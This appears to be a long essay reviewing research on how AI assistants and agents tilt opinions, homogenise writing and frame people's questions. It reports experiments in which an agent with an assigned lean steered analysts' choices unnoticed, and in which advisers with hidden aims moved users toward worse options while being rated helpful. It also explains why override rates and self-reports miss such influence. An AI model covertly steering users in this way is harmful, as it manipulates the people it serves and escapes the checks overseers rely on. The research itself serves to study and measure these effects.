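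The main analysis left out edits that changed which side a text took, because a writer would be unlikely to post them. The researchers counted these edits separately and found that most moved the text in the direction of the model's general bias. The table gives the figures for Gemma 3 12B and a newer OpenAI model.

| Topic | Model | Opposing texts that became supportive | Supportive texts that became opposing |
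|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | Gemma 3 12B | 60.8% | 0.4% |
| Feminism | GPT-5.6 Luna | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Gun control | Gemma 3 12B | 31.6% | 0.2% |
| Gun control | GPT-5.6 Luna | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | Gemma 3 12B | 0.3% | 21.8% |
| Death penalty | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheism | Gemma 3 12B | 1.3% | 19.3% |
| Atheism | GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.6% | 1.5% |

Some of these reversals look like misreadings. One tweet sarcastically called cracking summer ice "SO ALARMING" and tagged climate change as a hoax. A Mistral model turned it into a sincere warning with the hashtag #ClimateAction.

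The scores measure how confident the software is about which side a text takes, which is not quite the same as how strong the opinion seems to a reader. The software was least accurate on feminism, at 82 per cent, so the 60.8 per cent may include some errors. But when the researchers told Gemma to hold conservative or liberal views, the scores moved in the expected direction, which suggests that they reflect political slant. No human writers took part, so the study can't show how many of these edits people would have accepted.

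### One instruction to Grok

AI can also affect how people read each other's posts. On X, formerly Twitter, the "Explain this post" button asks the chatbot Grok for context. Tsirtsis and colleagues reconstructed this feature from instructions X had published. They had Grok explain 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts five times each, with three claims per explanation. Another model, GPT-5.4, then labelled the stance of each of the 1,170 claims.

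For pro-choice posts, 35 per cent of the claims supported the post's position and 10 per cent opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported it and only 4 per cent opposed it. The researchers estimated that a claim was 24 percentage points more likely to support the post's position if the post was pro-life than if it was pro-choice (95 per cent interval 9 to 38).

X's instructions include four guidelines on what makes a good explanation. The researchers removed each in turn and found that most of the imbalance came from the guideline to offer truthful insights, "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". Including it increased the imbalance by about 20 points, and without it there was no statistically clear imbalance.

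The pro-life posts may have been easier to support than the pro-choice ones, but that can't explain the guideline's effect, because the posts were the same with and without it. The test shows that a company can change the slant of a feature for all its users by editing one sentence. It doesn't show that X intended this result, and the guideline doesn't mention abortion. The posts date from 2016 and cover only abortion, so Grok may lean differently, or not at all, on other topics.

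### How a tilt can grow in a network

To estimate what such biases could do to public opinion, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. In the original, people repeatedly update their opinions by mixing a fixed starting view with the opinions of their neighbours, meaning the people who influence them. In the new version, AI alters the neighbours' opinions on the way:

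$$x_i(t+1)=\lambda_i\,x_i(0)+(1-\lambda_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\,f(x_j(t))$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>(t)* is person *i*'s opinion in round *t*, from 0 to 1, and *x<sub>i</sub>(0)* is their starting view. The stubbornness *λ<sub>i</sub>* is the weight they give that starting view. *W<sub>ij</sub>* is neighbour *j*'s share of the influence on person *i*, and these shares add up to 1. The function *f* turns the opinion a neighbour holds into the one that others see after the AI has edited or explained the post.

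In a simplified case, everyone starts at 0.5, gives their starting view a weight of 0.2 and their neighbours' expressed opinions a weight of 0.8, and uses an AI that adds 0.02 to every opinion they express. In the first round, people see opinions of 0.52, so they move to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.52, or 0.516. In the second, the AI raises this to 0.536 when they express it, and they move to about 0.529. Each round's output feeds into the next, as in autocomplete's feedback loop.

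The rise slows because everyone's starting view keeps pulling them back. If *d* is the final distance from 0.5, it has to satisfy

$$d=0.8\,(d+0.02),$$

which gives *d* = 0.08. Average opinion therefore settles at 0.58, four times the tilt away from where it began. If the AI's changes were instead random and averaged zero, the average would stay at 0.5.

The multiplier depends heavily on how much people influence each other:

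| Weight on neighbours | Final shift from a tilt of 0.02 | Multiple of the tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.009 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.080 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.180 | 9 |

If people give their neighbours' views a weight below 0.5, the final shift is smaller than the tilt. Nobody has measured this weight for a town arguing about fracking, and it might be very low for people with firm views.

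The fourfold result also assumes that:

- Everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others.
- The AI alters every opinion in every round.
- Readers take the altered opinion as the writer's own and don't discount it.
- The discussion continues for many rounds, with no outside news.
- The tilt stays at 0.02 however far opinion has moved.

If only 60 per cent of people used the AI, and they were as influential as everyone else, the final shift would be 0.048 instead of 0.08. The 0.08 shift builds gradually, reaching 0.016 after one round and about 0.07 after ten.

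The last assumption is the least realistic, and Tsirtsis and colleagues replace it in their own analysis. Their AI pulls opinions part of the way towards a fixed point, so the tilt shrinks as people approach that point. They compare it to an "invisible neighbor" who influences everyone and never changes their mind. For equally stubborn people with equal total influence, the final shift in the average is the initial tilt multiplied by

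$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda+(1-\lambda)(1-m)},$$

where *m* is the share of a person's own opinion that survives the edit. Suppose the AI moves every opinion a tenth of the way towards 0.7, so that *m* is 0.9. It would initially move 0.5 to 0.52, the same tilt as before. But with stubbornness of 0.2 the multiplier is 2.9, and opinion settles at about 0.557 instead of 0.58. The multiplier approaches four only as *m* approaches 1.

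### Simulations on real networks

The researchers then ran the model on real networks from Twitter, Facebook and Google Plus. The Twitter network had about 81,000 users and 1.77 million connections. They estimated *f* from Gemma 3 12B's actual edits. In each simulation, which ran for 100 rounds, the AI edited every post by some randomly chosen users.

In one simulation, most users started out against abortion. The average opinion stayed against it without AI, but became more favourable to abortion as more users had the AI edit their posts. When 60 per cent of users did so, the long-run shift in average opinion was up to about nine times the average bias that the AI's edits would add to users' starting opinions. The shift was largest when users were easily influenced and the two sides were almost equal, with the AI favouring the minority.

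People with strong opinions might be less willing to let AI edit their posts. In a variant of the model that allowed for this, the average still moved in the AI's direction.

The simulations used real networks but invented the users' opinions and stubbornness. The researchers assigned opinions at random, whereas friends often agree with each other, and that could change how a bias spreads. These results show that a small bias can grow under plausible rules, but not that it has done so on any platform. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study of real users to find out whether it has.

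### When people's writing becomes more alike

The same AI can both tilt opinions, which moves their average, and homogenise them, which reduces the differences between people. If it moves every opinion a tenth of the way towards 0.7, two people who are 0.40 apart will appear to be 0.36 apart.

Research on homogenisation began with studies of simple tools. For *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) had 109 people write 1,308 photo captions on a phone keyboard. They counted a word as predictable if the software's three suggestions would have included it before the writer typed its first letter. They could apply this measure even to captions written with suggestions switched off.

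Captions contained about 6.7 unpredictable words without suggestions and 5.6 with them. Those written with suggestions were also slightly shorter and seemed to contain fewer colour words. The researchers think a suggestion may sometimes lead people to skip a word. For example, someone about to write "green tennis court" might see "tennis" suggested and leave out "green". Participants still strongly preferred having suggestions.

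The researchers measured how predictable each caption was. They didn't measure how similar different people's captions were, though writing that follows the same software's predictions should become more alike. They also don't claim that commercial keyboards have the same effect. Their software was trained on image captions, and they encouraged some participants to use the suggestions.

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, directly measured similarity between stories. They asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories, and randomly allowed some to get one idea from GPT-4 and others to get up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Stories by writers who could get up to five ideas scored 8.1 per cent higher for novelty and 9 per cent higher for usefulness, which included how publishable they seemed, than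 stories by writers without access to GPT-4's ideas. The least creative writers improved the most.

But the stories in the AI groups were also more similar to each other. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average similarity was 0.9 points higher with one AI idea and 0.7 points higher with up to five. These differences are small, equal to 10.7 and 8.9 per cent of the range of scores among stories written without AI. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer benefits from using the AI while readers as a group get less variety.

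Later work has found similar effects in other kinds of writing. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites evidence that AI support can make different writers' texts more alike in vocabulary and meaning and shift culturally distinct writing towards styles the model represents more strongly.

### Whether better prompts restore variety

If homogenisation comes from everyone getting similar ideas, varying the AI's instructions might prevent it. The evidence is mixed. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) found no loss of variety when the ideas came from an AI playing different characters, though the study was small. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), which examines product ideas, found less variety than among human ideas even when prompts assigned the AI random personas. (*Human Thinking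 under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) tests another approach, giving writers two assistants with different roles.)

For *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini revise each of 1,375 student essays about car-free cities or the American electoral college with three different prompts. The first was a general request to improve the essay. The second was a request for a stronger argument, counterarguments with rebuttals, and better links between paragraphs. The third was an instruction to rewrite the essay in the model's own way. GPT-5 then scored every version on five features, and the researchers measured how much the scores varied between essays.

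| Feature | Change in variance, "improve" | Change in variance, specific prompt | Change in variance, "rewrite" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion (links between and within paragraphs) | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Range of perspectives | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |

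The specific prompt reversed homogenisation, but only for depth of argument. Some of the lost variety was no great loss, since the essays became more alike in cohesion mainly because the weak ones improved. With the "improve" prompt, the average cohesion score rose from 2.09 to 4.07 out of 5 for the weakest third of essays and from 3.49 to 4.12 for the strongest third.

These scores measure how well an essay is argued but not which ideas it contains. If GPT-5 mini added the same two counterarguments to every essay, the essays could still get different scores for depth while their content became more alike. The finding that a prompt can reverse homogenisation therefore doesn't show that the prompt restores variety of ideas. No students took part in the revisions, so nobody could reject a change. The researchers had also not yet checked GPT-5's scores against human experts' scores.

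### The diversity of questions

All these studies measure captions, stories, ideas or essays. Nobody appears to have measured whether autocomplete, suggested questions or chat assistants make ordinary users' questions more alike.

The closest evidence comes from science. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, had AI systems read small sets of related papers and propose a new research question and method. They collected 219,655 proposals in 155 research areas, using five language models and five ways of organising the work. They measured the average distance between the embeddings of proposals in the same area. It was 0.554, which is 7.5 per cent less than the 0.599 for papers by human researchers.

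Mixing models did not close the gap, as the average distance between proposals from different models was 0.570, still below the human figure. The proposals also stayed closer to the papers the AI had read than later human research did, although the models were instructed to produce novel ideas.

Part of the difference may be stylistic, as in Abdulhai and colleagues' comparison of edited essays. More importantly, Tang and Yang studied AI systems working alone. A scientist working with such a system might reject the obvious proposals or develop one into something unusual. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that the range of questions will narrow if every researcher asks the same system what to study, but adds that more capable systems might compensate by deliberately varying their assumptions and methods.

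Suggestions could widen or narrow the range of questions the town's residents ask. If most residents would have asked only whether drilling is safe, a good set of suggestions might lead them to ask other questions too. If they would have started from different concerns, such as noise, royalties or the school budget, the same suggestions might lead them all to ask about drinking water.

Studies of what people write can't show whether these tools narrow the range of questions people ask. If two hundred residents sent the council quite different letters about drinking water, a researcher comparing the letters would find plenty of variety, even if no resident had asked who would pay to seal the wells.

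## Why override rates miss this influence, and what can measure it

An override rate would not reveal the missing question about sealing the wells either, because people can reject only the recommendations they receive. Similarly, the commission that Bachrach and Baratz described could veto only what the mayor proposed. The rate can also miss influence on questions people do ask, because a question's framing can change both the AI's recommendation and the person's conclusion, so that the two still agree. Researchers can measure this influence by randomly varying which option an AI favours, or whether people have the AI.

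### Equal override rates, different conclusions

Suppose 200 county officials each use an AI assistant to evaluate a local job-training scheme and decide whether to expand it. The assistant suggests that 100 of them ask whether trainees earn more afterwards, and that the other 100 ask whether the scheme pays for itself. Both are sensible questions. The assistant then gives each official a recommendation based on the question and the local figures. The numbers below are invented.

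| | "Do trainees earn more?" | "Does it pay for itself?" |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant recommends expanding | 80 | 30 |
| Assistant recommends against expanding | 20 | 70 |
| Officials who reject advice to expand | 5 | 5 |
| Officials who reject advice not to expand | 5 | 5 |
| Officials who conclude "expand" | 80 | 30 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |

The suggested question changed the share concluding "expand" by 50 percentage points, but a manager who looked only at override rates would think the two groups were equally independent of the assistant.

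The same point holds in general. Let *r* be the share of people whom the AI advises to expand, *a* the share who get that advice and reject it, and *b* the share who get the opposite advice and reject it. Then

$$\text{override rate}=a+b,\qquad \text{share concluding "expand"}=r-a+b.$$

Framing changes *r*, which appears only in the second formula. If both groups override 10 per cent of recommendations, the shares concluding that they should expand could differ by anything from 0 to 100 percentage points. Suppose each group has 100 people. In the first, the AI advises 90 to expand and they agree, while the other ten override its advice not to, so all 100 choose to expand. In the second, the AI advises only ten to expand and all ten refuse, while the other 90 accept its advice not to, so nobody chooses to expand.

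Telling officials to be more sceptical might not help. If each group overrode 20 recommendations, ten in each direction, the override rate would double and the gap would still be 50 points.

An override rate shows whether people ever disagree with an AI, and a rate near zero is a warning if the AI is known to make mistakes. But it can't distinguish people the AI influenced from people who would have reached the same conclusion alone.

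### Choices without a correct answer

Many researchers go further and compare people's decisions with a correct answer. By this standard approach, people rely on an AI too much when they accept a wrong recommendation and too little when they reject a right one. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin pointed out that the approach depends on having a correct answer.

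This works well in medicine. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers found fewer of the difficult cancers with the tool. The researchers could measure the harm because each mammogram either showed a cancer or did not.

No such fact settles whether an official should ask about earnings or about costs, so an official who accepts the assistant's question hasn't relied on it too much or too little in the usual sense. Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, adds that a review that looks only for errors will miss this influence, because nothing in the decision is wrong.

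Some framings are clearly wrong, such as a rewritten query about the wrong tax form, and the usual measures can detect those. For the rest, researchers can ask whether a person would have chosen differently if the AI had favoured the other option. They can't observe the same person under both conditions, but they can randomly assign which option the AI favours and compare the groups' choices.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

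Herdagdelen and colleagues did this with professional analysts and Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent, a program that writes and runs code on a user's instructions. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), they wanted to test the assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

The 50 analysts worked in causal inference, which uses data to estimate the effect of something. They received data on a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a voluntary advisory service. The board wanted to expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 per cent and to discontinue it otherwise. It had not said how to measure productivity.

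Each analyst had to make four choices to reach an estimate. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options. *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports how often analysts chose the option their agent favoured.

| Choice | The two options | Analysts who followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield for each unit of operating cost | 92% |
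| Weight of each farm | Every farm equal, or larger producers count for more | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Change over time in enrolled farms against change in others, or a direct comparison with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only, or all members | 81% |

Each choice could change the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to determine whether it meets the board's threshold for expansion. For example, an estimate of 5 per cent would support expansion, but 2 per cent would not.

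For every analyst and every choice, a virtual coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions required the agent to treat this option as its own view, raise it when the analysis reached that choice, and make the strongest case for it that the data allowed. The instructions forbade the agent to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and let it change its position if the evidence clearly refuted that position. The analysts did not know about the coin flips, and Cornelißen reports that none of them suspected that the agent's position had been set in advance.

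### From 86 per cent to 72 points

Across the four choices, analysts chose the option the agent leaned towards 86 per cent of the time. Even if the agent had no influence, they would have matched its lean about half the time by chance, so the 86 per cent figure overstates the agent's effect.

To find the effect, call the two options A and B. Let *p<sub>A</sub>* be the share of analysts who choose A when the agent favours A, and *p<sub>B</sub>* the share who choose A when it favours B. The effect of the lean is the difference between them, which Herdagdelen and colleagues estimated at 72 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60 to 83. If the agent favours each option for half the analysts, the rate of agreement is

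$$\tfrac12 p_A+\tfrac12(1-p_B)=\tfrac12\,(1+p_A-p_B)=\tfrac12\,(1+0.72)=0.86.$$

The formula holds even if one option is more popular. Suppose 96 per cent of analysts choose A when the agent favours A, and 24 per cent choose A when the agent favours B. The difference is 72 points. Agreement is 96 per cent in the first group and 76 per cent in the second, an average of 86 per cent.

If no analyst chose an option just to defy the agent, 72 per cent of the choices depended on the coin and 28 per cent would have been the same either way. Half of that 28 per cent matched the agent's recommendation by luck. A company logging overrides would have recorded only the other half, an override rate of 14 per cent. It would have recorded the same rate for an agent that had no influence but correctly guessed what analysts would prefer 86 per cent of the time.

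凤凰网 reports 38 cases in which analysts stated a preference before the agent gave its own. They switched sides 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed and 6 per cent when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent wrote the code, then argued against two of the plan's choices, and the analyst agreed to use its recommendation.

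That analyst was unusual in having a plan. Cornelißen reports that in 77 per cent of decisions the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position, and that in 39 per cent the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom explained why a competent person might choose the other option. Much of its influence therefore came from proposing an answer first, as autocomplete does when someone has typed only a few words.

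### The effect on the final recommendation

The agent was also randomly assigned to favour or oppose expanding the service, which was the final question analysts had to answer. Its direct influence here was weaker. When it favoured expansion, 54 per cent of analysts recommended it, compared with 36 per cent when it was opposed. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 points, with a p-value of 0.069, so by the usual standard it could be due to chance. A trial of 50 people is too small to measure an effect of that size well. A simple comparison of two groups of 25 on one yes-or-no question has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is nearly 40 points or larger.

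The researchers attribute the weaker effect to the board's threshold. Once an analyst had an estimate, the threshold mostly determined the recommendation, so the agent had little room to influence it.

But the estimate depended on the four earlier choices. Coin flips had set which way the agent leaned on each one. In an exploratory analysis, those leans alone, without any information about the analyst's work, were enough to predict 82 per cent of the recommendations to the board to expand or discontinue. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time.

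This prediction needs a new sample to confirm it. Four coin flips can land in 16 combinations, and there were at most 50 recommendations to predict, so some of the accuracy may be due to chance. The direction makes sense, though, given how strongly the leans affected the choices and how much the choices affected the estimate.

Going by the shares above, the agent's final advice and the analyst's final recommendation disagreed in at least two-fifths of cases. That override rate would look like strong evidence of independent judgment to an overseer who compared only the two, although the agent had already influenced most of the choices behind the recommendation.

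### The analysts' own explanations

After the task, the researchers asked the analysts why they had made each choice, without letting them reread their conversations with the agent. Most remembered their choices accurately. In their explanations, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. Fifty-two per cent rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

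The other 85 per cent of analysts may still have been aware of the agent's help. They were asked why they had preferred one option, and a reason can be good regardless of who first offered it. Some may also have known the arguments already, although that is a less likely explanation for the near-identical wording. Still, the answers show that a board reading them would seldom have learned where the reasons came from.

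The analysts' confidence ratings would not have helped the board either. On a scale from 0 (no better than a coin flip) to 100 (would stake their professional reputation on it), analysts who followed the agent on all four choices averaged 71, while those who departed from it at least once averaged 73.

According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. The trial had only 50 analysts, so it could have missed a moderate benefit from experience. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) gives some reason to expect one. In that study, 20 professionals thought aloud while completing a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work closely. People who delegated more finished more of the test but were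 more likely to produce invalid solutions.

The two findings are compatible. Careful checking can expose an invalid solution, but both options were valid in each of the cooperative's choices, so an expert could check the agent's reasoning, find nothing wrong and accept it.

### How far the trial's results reach

Analysts may have gone along with the agent because they didn't care much which defensible option they used. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or merely acquiesced. Accepting a reasonable suggestion on a minor choice saves time and need not reflect poor judgment, but these choices were not minor, because together they largely determined the recommendation.

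The researchers told the agent to argue for one side, so the 72-point effect may not apply to an agent with ordinary instructions. Ordinary agents still favour some options. Cornelißen reports that when the agent wasn't assigned a side, it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. But an agent with no assigned side might defend its choices less forcefully or mention the alternatives more often.

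The trial also used only one task, with synthetic data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. People who know farming might have held firmer views on how to measure a farm's productivity.

The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering late gives weaker protection against researchers choosing whichever analysis gives the best result. This matters little for the 72-point effect, since the lowest plausible figure is still 60, but more for the uncertain results, such as the 17-point effect.

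### Advice in place of "I don't know"

Every analyst in the main comparison had an agent, so the trial could measure the effect of the agent's lean but not the effect of having an agent. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) randomly varied whether people had AI advice and counted how often they declined to answer.

In five experiments, researchers asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. They chose details that rarely appear in online text, so that the language model they used would almost always be wrong. A participant who accepted its answer was therefore not deferring to a reliable source. Everyone could write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank.

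In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the share of questions that people declined to answer, first without AI advice and then with it.

| Experiment | Participants | How the AI's answer appeared | No money at stake | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | On request | 36% → 6% | – |
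| 1b | 310 | On request | 44% → 3% | – |
| 2 | 812 | On request | 17% → 1% | 21% → 2% |
| 3 | 843 | On request | 32% → 2% | 41% → 8% |
| 4 | 853 | Automatically | 35% → 1% | 39% → 7% |

The last experiment most resembles autocomplete and suggested questions, because participants saw the AI's answers without asking for them. They declined those answers about as rarely as people who had to ask.

When no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5 per cent of the questions right and people with it got 9.2 per cent. Those with AI answered more questions but gave fewer correct answers, so some of them must have got questions wrong that they would have got right without it. They were also far more confident. In the second experiment, they rated their confidence at 75.9 out of 100 on average, compared with 29.6 for people without AI.

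Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people more willing to decline, and that AI advice would weaken this effect. They found no evidence that AI advice weakened it. Money made people request advice less often, from 5.27 to 4.53 times out of six in the third experiment, and made those with AI more accurate. So people could hold back when they had a reason to, but the sums were small and most of the gap remained.

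The results cover film trivia and an AI that was nearly always wrong. If an AI were usually right, accepting its answer would often be better than declining, and nobody knows whether "I don't know" responses would fall as much. The researchers also counted random typing as declining, so some of those responses may reflect inattention.

The researchers wrote the questions in these experiments, so the experiments did not study question framing. But they did measure something that an override rate leaves out. If a person would have written "I don't know" but accepts the AI's answer, the override rate counts that as agreement. For someone still working out what to ask, not knowing is also a reason to keep looking. The resident might stop after one plausible answer about groundwater and never ask about royalties.

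### What each measure can detect

| Measure | What it compares | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | The AI's recommendation and the person's decision | Open disagreement | Influence on the question or on earlier choices |
| Self-report | The person's own account with what researchers know from elsewhere | Influence that people notice and mention | Influence they overlook, forget or deny |
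| Randomised leans | People whose AI favours opposite options | How far the AI's preference moves a choice | Effects that are the same whichever option it favours |
| Randomised availability | People with and without the AI | The overall effect of having it | Which feature caused the effect, and opposite effects that cancel out |

Self-reports are easy to collect, and only they can show whether people feel a decision is theirs, but they can be very poor evidence of influence. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about money or emotional problems. Some of the advisers had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option. These advisers moved preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and up to 20 in the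 emotional ones.

In the emotional decisions, 86.5 per cent of people called an adviser with a hidden aim helpful, compared with 87.2 per cent for the neutral adviser, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed a clear difference. The gap was wider in the financial decisions, at 86.8 against 97.5 per cent. Ratings were therefore of some use in distinguishing the advisers, but most people still called an adviser that was working against them helpful.

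Randomly assigning which side the AI favours avoids this problem because people don't have to notice its influence. But both groups have an AI, so comparing them can't detect effects that the two versions share. The cooperative's analysts could also have recommended a one-year trial of the service. If the agent discouraged that compromise equally often whichever side it took, comparing the two groups wouldn't show the effect. A comparison with analysts who had no agent could reveal that the agent made them less likely to recommend a trial.

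Randomised availability has the opposite weakness, because it can miss shifts that cancel out in the average. To find them, researchers would have to look at how widely opinions vary, or record each person's view beforehand. An experiment with three groups, one without AI and two with AIs that lean in opposite directions, could detect both kinds of effect.

Researchers also have to identify the options before they can randomise which one the tool favours. They could do this for the cooperative because they had designed the choices, but the resident's inquiry has no fixed list of options. For open questions like hers, researchers would instead have to vary whether the tool is available.

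Detecting small effects requires large samples. A simple experiment needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference on a choice that splits people evenly. A search company could find that many users within minutes, but an employer with 30 analysts has too few. A company running such a test would also have to give some users a deliberately slanted assistant, which is easier to justify when both options are defensible and the company tells those users afterwards.

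### Teachers, librarians and editors

People have always had help forming their questions. A teacher decides which causes of a war to put in the essay title, a librarian picks three books from a shelf of 50, and an editor tells a reporter that the real story is the cost. It may therefore seem unfair to object when software helps frame questions too.

Nobody has an unframed question against which to measure an AI's influence, because a person left alone would still draw on headlines, neighbours and habit. This counts against any attempt to measure how far an AI has moved someone from their "true" question. Randomised leans avoid the problem because the method compares two framings with each other, and neither has to be neutral.

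The help can also be very valuable. According to 凤凰网, another 11 analysts evaluated the cooperative's service without AI, and six of them made serious errors in method or code. Only three of the 50 analysts who used the agent made such errors, and the median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without it. The 11 appear to have chosen to work without AI, so the comparison may partly reflect differences between the two groups. Still, a board might reasonably prefer a sound analysis that takes its framing from the agent to an independent one with a fatal mistake.

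The trial also had no group working with a human colleague who argued for one side. A confident colleague might have been just as persuasive. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion, which suggests human advice is less persuasive. But that research involved different tasks, and an adviser who offers an opinion differs from a partner who also writes the code.

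So the objection refutes the claim that framing someone's question is wrong in itself, but it doesn't settle how much framing people should accept from one source, or on what terms.

### When help becomes displacement

The philosopher Roberto Casati, whom Marcoccia and colleagues cite, distinguishes tools that support a mental function from tools that take it over. A calculator takes over long division, and few people mind. Deciding what to ask is different, because the question determines which facts and values the person goes on to consider. Four tests help to distinguish support from displacement:

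- Awareness: the person knows that someone or something else proposed the question.
- Endorsement on reflection: the person would still choose the question after hearing a good case for another.
- Ease of exit: the person can ask something else at little cost.
- Variety of sources: people can get different framings from different places.

A good librarian passes all four tests. The reader knows who chose the books, can ask why, can return to the shelf and can visit another library. A school system with a single compulsory textbook does worse, especially on variety, so the tests don't automatically favour humans over software.

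People who use AI agents are often unaware of the agents' influence. The analysts knew they were using an agent but did not suspect that it had an assigned position, and most participants in the co-writing experiments did not recognise their assistant's bias. The analysts would have learned nothing new from an "AI-assisted" label. They needed to know that there was a choice to make, that the agent favoured one option, and how the other option would have changed the estimate.

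Endorsement is harder to test, because the influence may have shaped the person's later opinion of it. Two analysts with opposite coin flips might each sincerely defend their own method. Researchers could show analysts in both groups the best case for each option, along with both estimates, and let them choose again. If the two groups made similar choices, their first choices had depended on hearing only one side. If they stayed far apart, the agent's influence would have persisted after reflection, and each analyst's endorsement would be poor evidence of independent judgment.

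Ease of exit has to mean more than having another option on the screen. In the film experiments, participants could always write "I don't know", which took no research and carried no penalty, but almost nobody did once an AI answer was available.

An assistant can pass the first three tests for each resident and still fail the fourth, if the whole town ends up asking about drinking water. According to 凤凰网, Herdagdelen and colleagues warn of a similar problem among experts, arguing that if many teams use one model with the same default leanings, the teams' agreement could create a false consensus. Ten reports that all measured yield per hectare because the same agent advised it would give a board less reassurance than ten independent reports.

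### Whether small losses of influence add up

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their society without any AI seizing power, through steps that could each be small and welcome. In their account, economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human work and participation. As AI replaces those contributions, people lose some of their influence, and a loss in one area can make it harder for them to defend their interests in another.

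Question framing could be one way people lose influence. An analyst who accepts one suggested measure gives up very little control. But if AI agents choose the measures in most reports, and the next generation of agents learns from those reports, people may have less and less say in what the reports examine, even if they still sign every recommendation.

Whether such losses accumulate depends on how much influence people regain. Suppose someone starts out framing all their own questions, and each year an assistant starts framing 5 per cent of those that remain. If the person never takes any back, they will frame fewer than half of their questions after 14 years, and the share will keep falling towards zero. If each year they also take back 5 per cent of the questions they have lost, the share settles at 50 per cent, and if they take back 20 per cent, it settles at 80 per cent.

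These rates are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement over how strong recovery will be. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that it will be weak, since people need influence to regain it. But recovery could be stronger because people change tools, tire of stale suggestions and learn from decisions that turn out badly. Competing companies might also profit from offering a different view.

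The experiments were too short to show whether people gradually become less able to frame their own questions. The analysts worked with the agent for about an hour, and the film questions took less time. A 72-point effect within one task does not show that analysts will frame fewer of their own questions a year later, and a small effect would not rule it out. An employer could collect better evidence by having staff do a random sample of cases without AI every few months. If the questions they raised on those cases became fewer, or closer to the ones the agent usually suggests, the loss would be accumulating. If the questions stayed as varied as before, staff would still be able to frame their own, even if they seldom did so with the agent running.

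## Design changes and legal rules that return the question to the user

Warning people about a biased writing assistant did not stop it from shifting their opinions, so changing the software is more promising. Designers can delay the first suggestion, show people how a system has rewritten their query, or help them judge the results. Researchers have tested some of these changes, with mixed results. Legal rules mostly apply after someone has complained or a company has put a product on the market.

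### Before the first suggestion

The simplest change is to ask for the user's own words before suggesting any. A search box could wait until the resident had typed a full question, and a writing tool could ask for a rough draft. She could then compare the suggestions with what she had written. Röttger and colleagues found that AI distorted readers' impressions less when it worked from a paragraph the writer had already finished. But stating a view first offers limited protection, since analysts in the Claude Code trial often gave up a stated preference when the agent disagreed.

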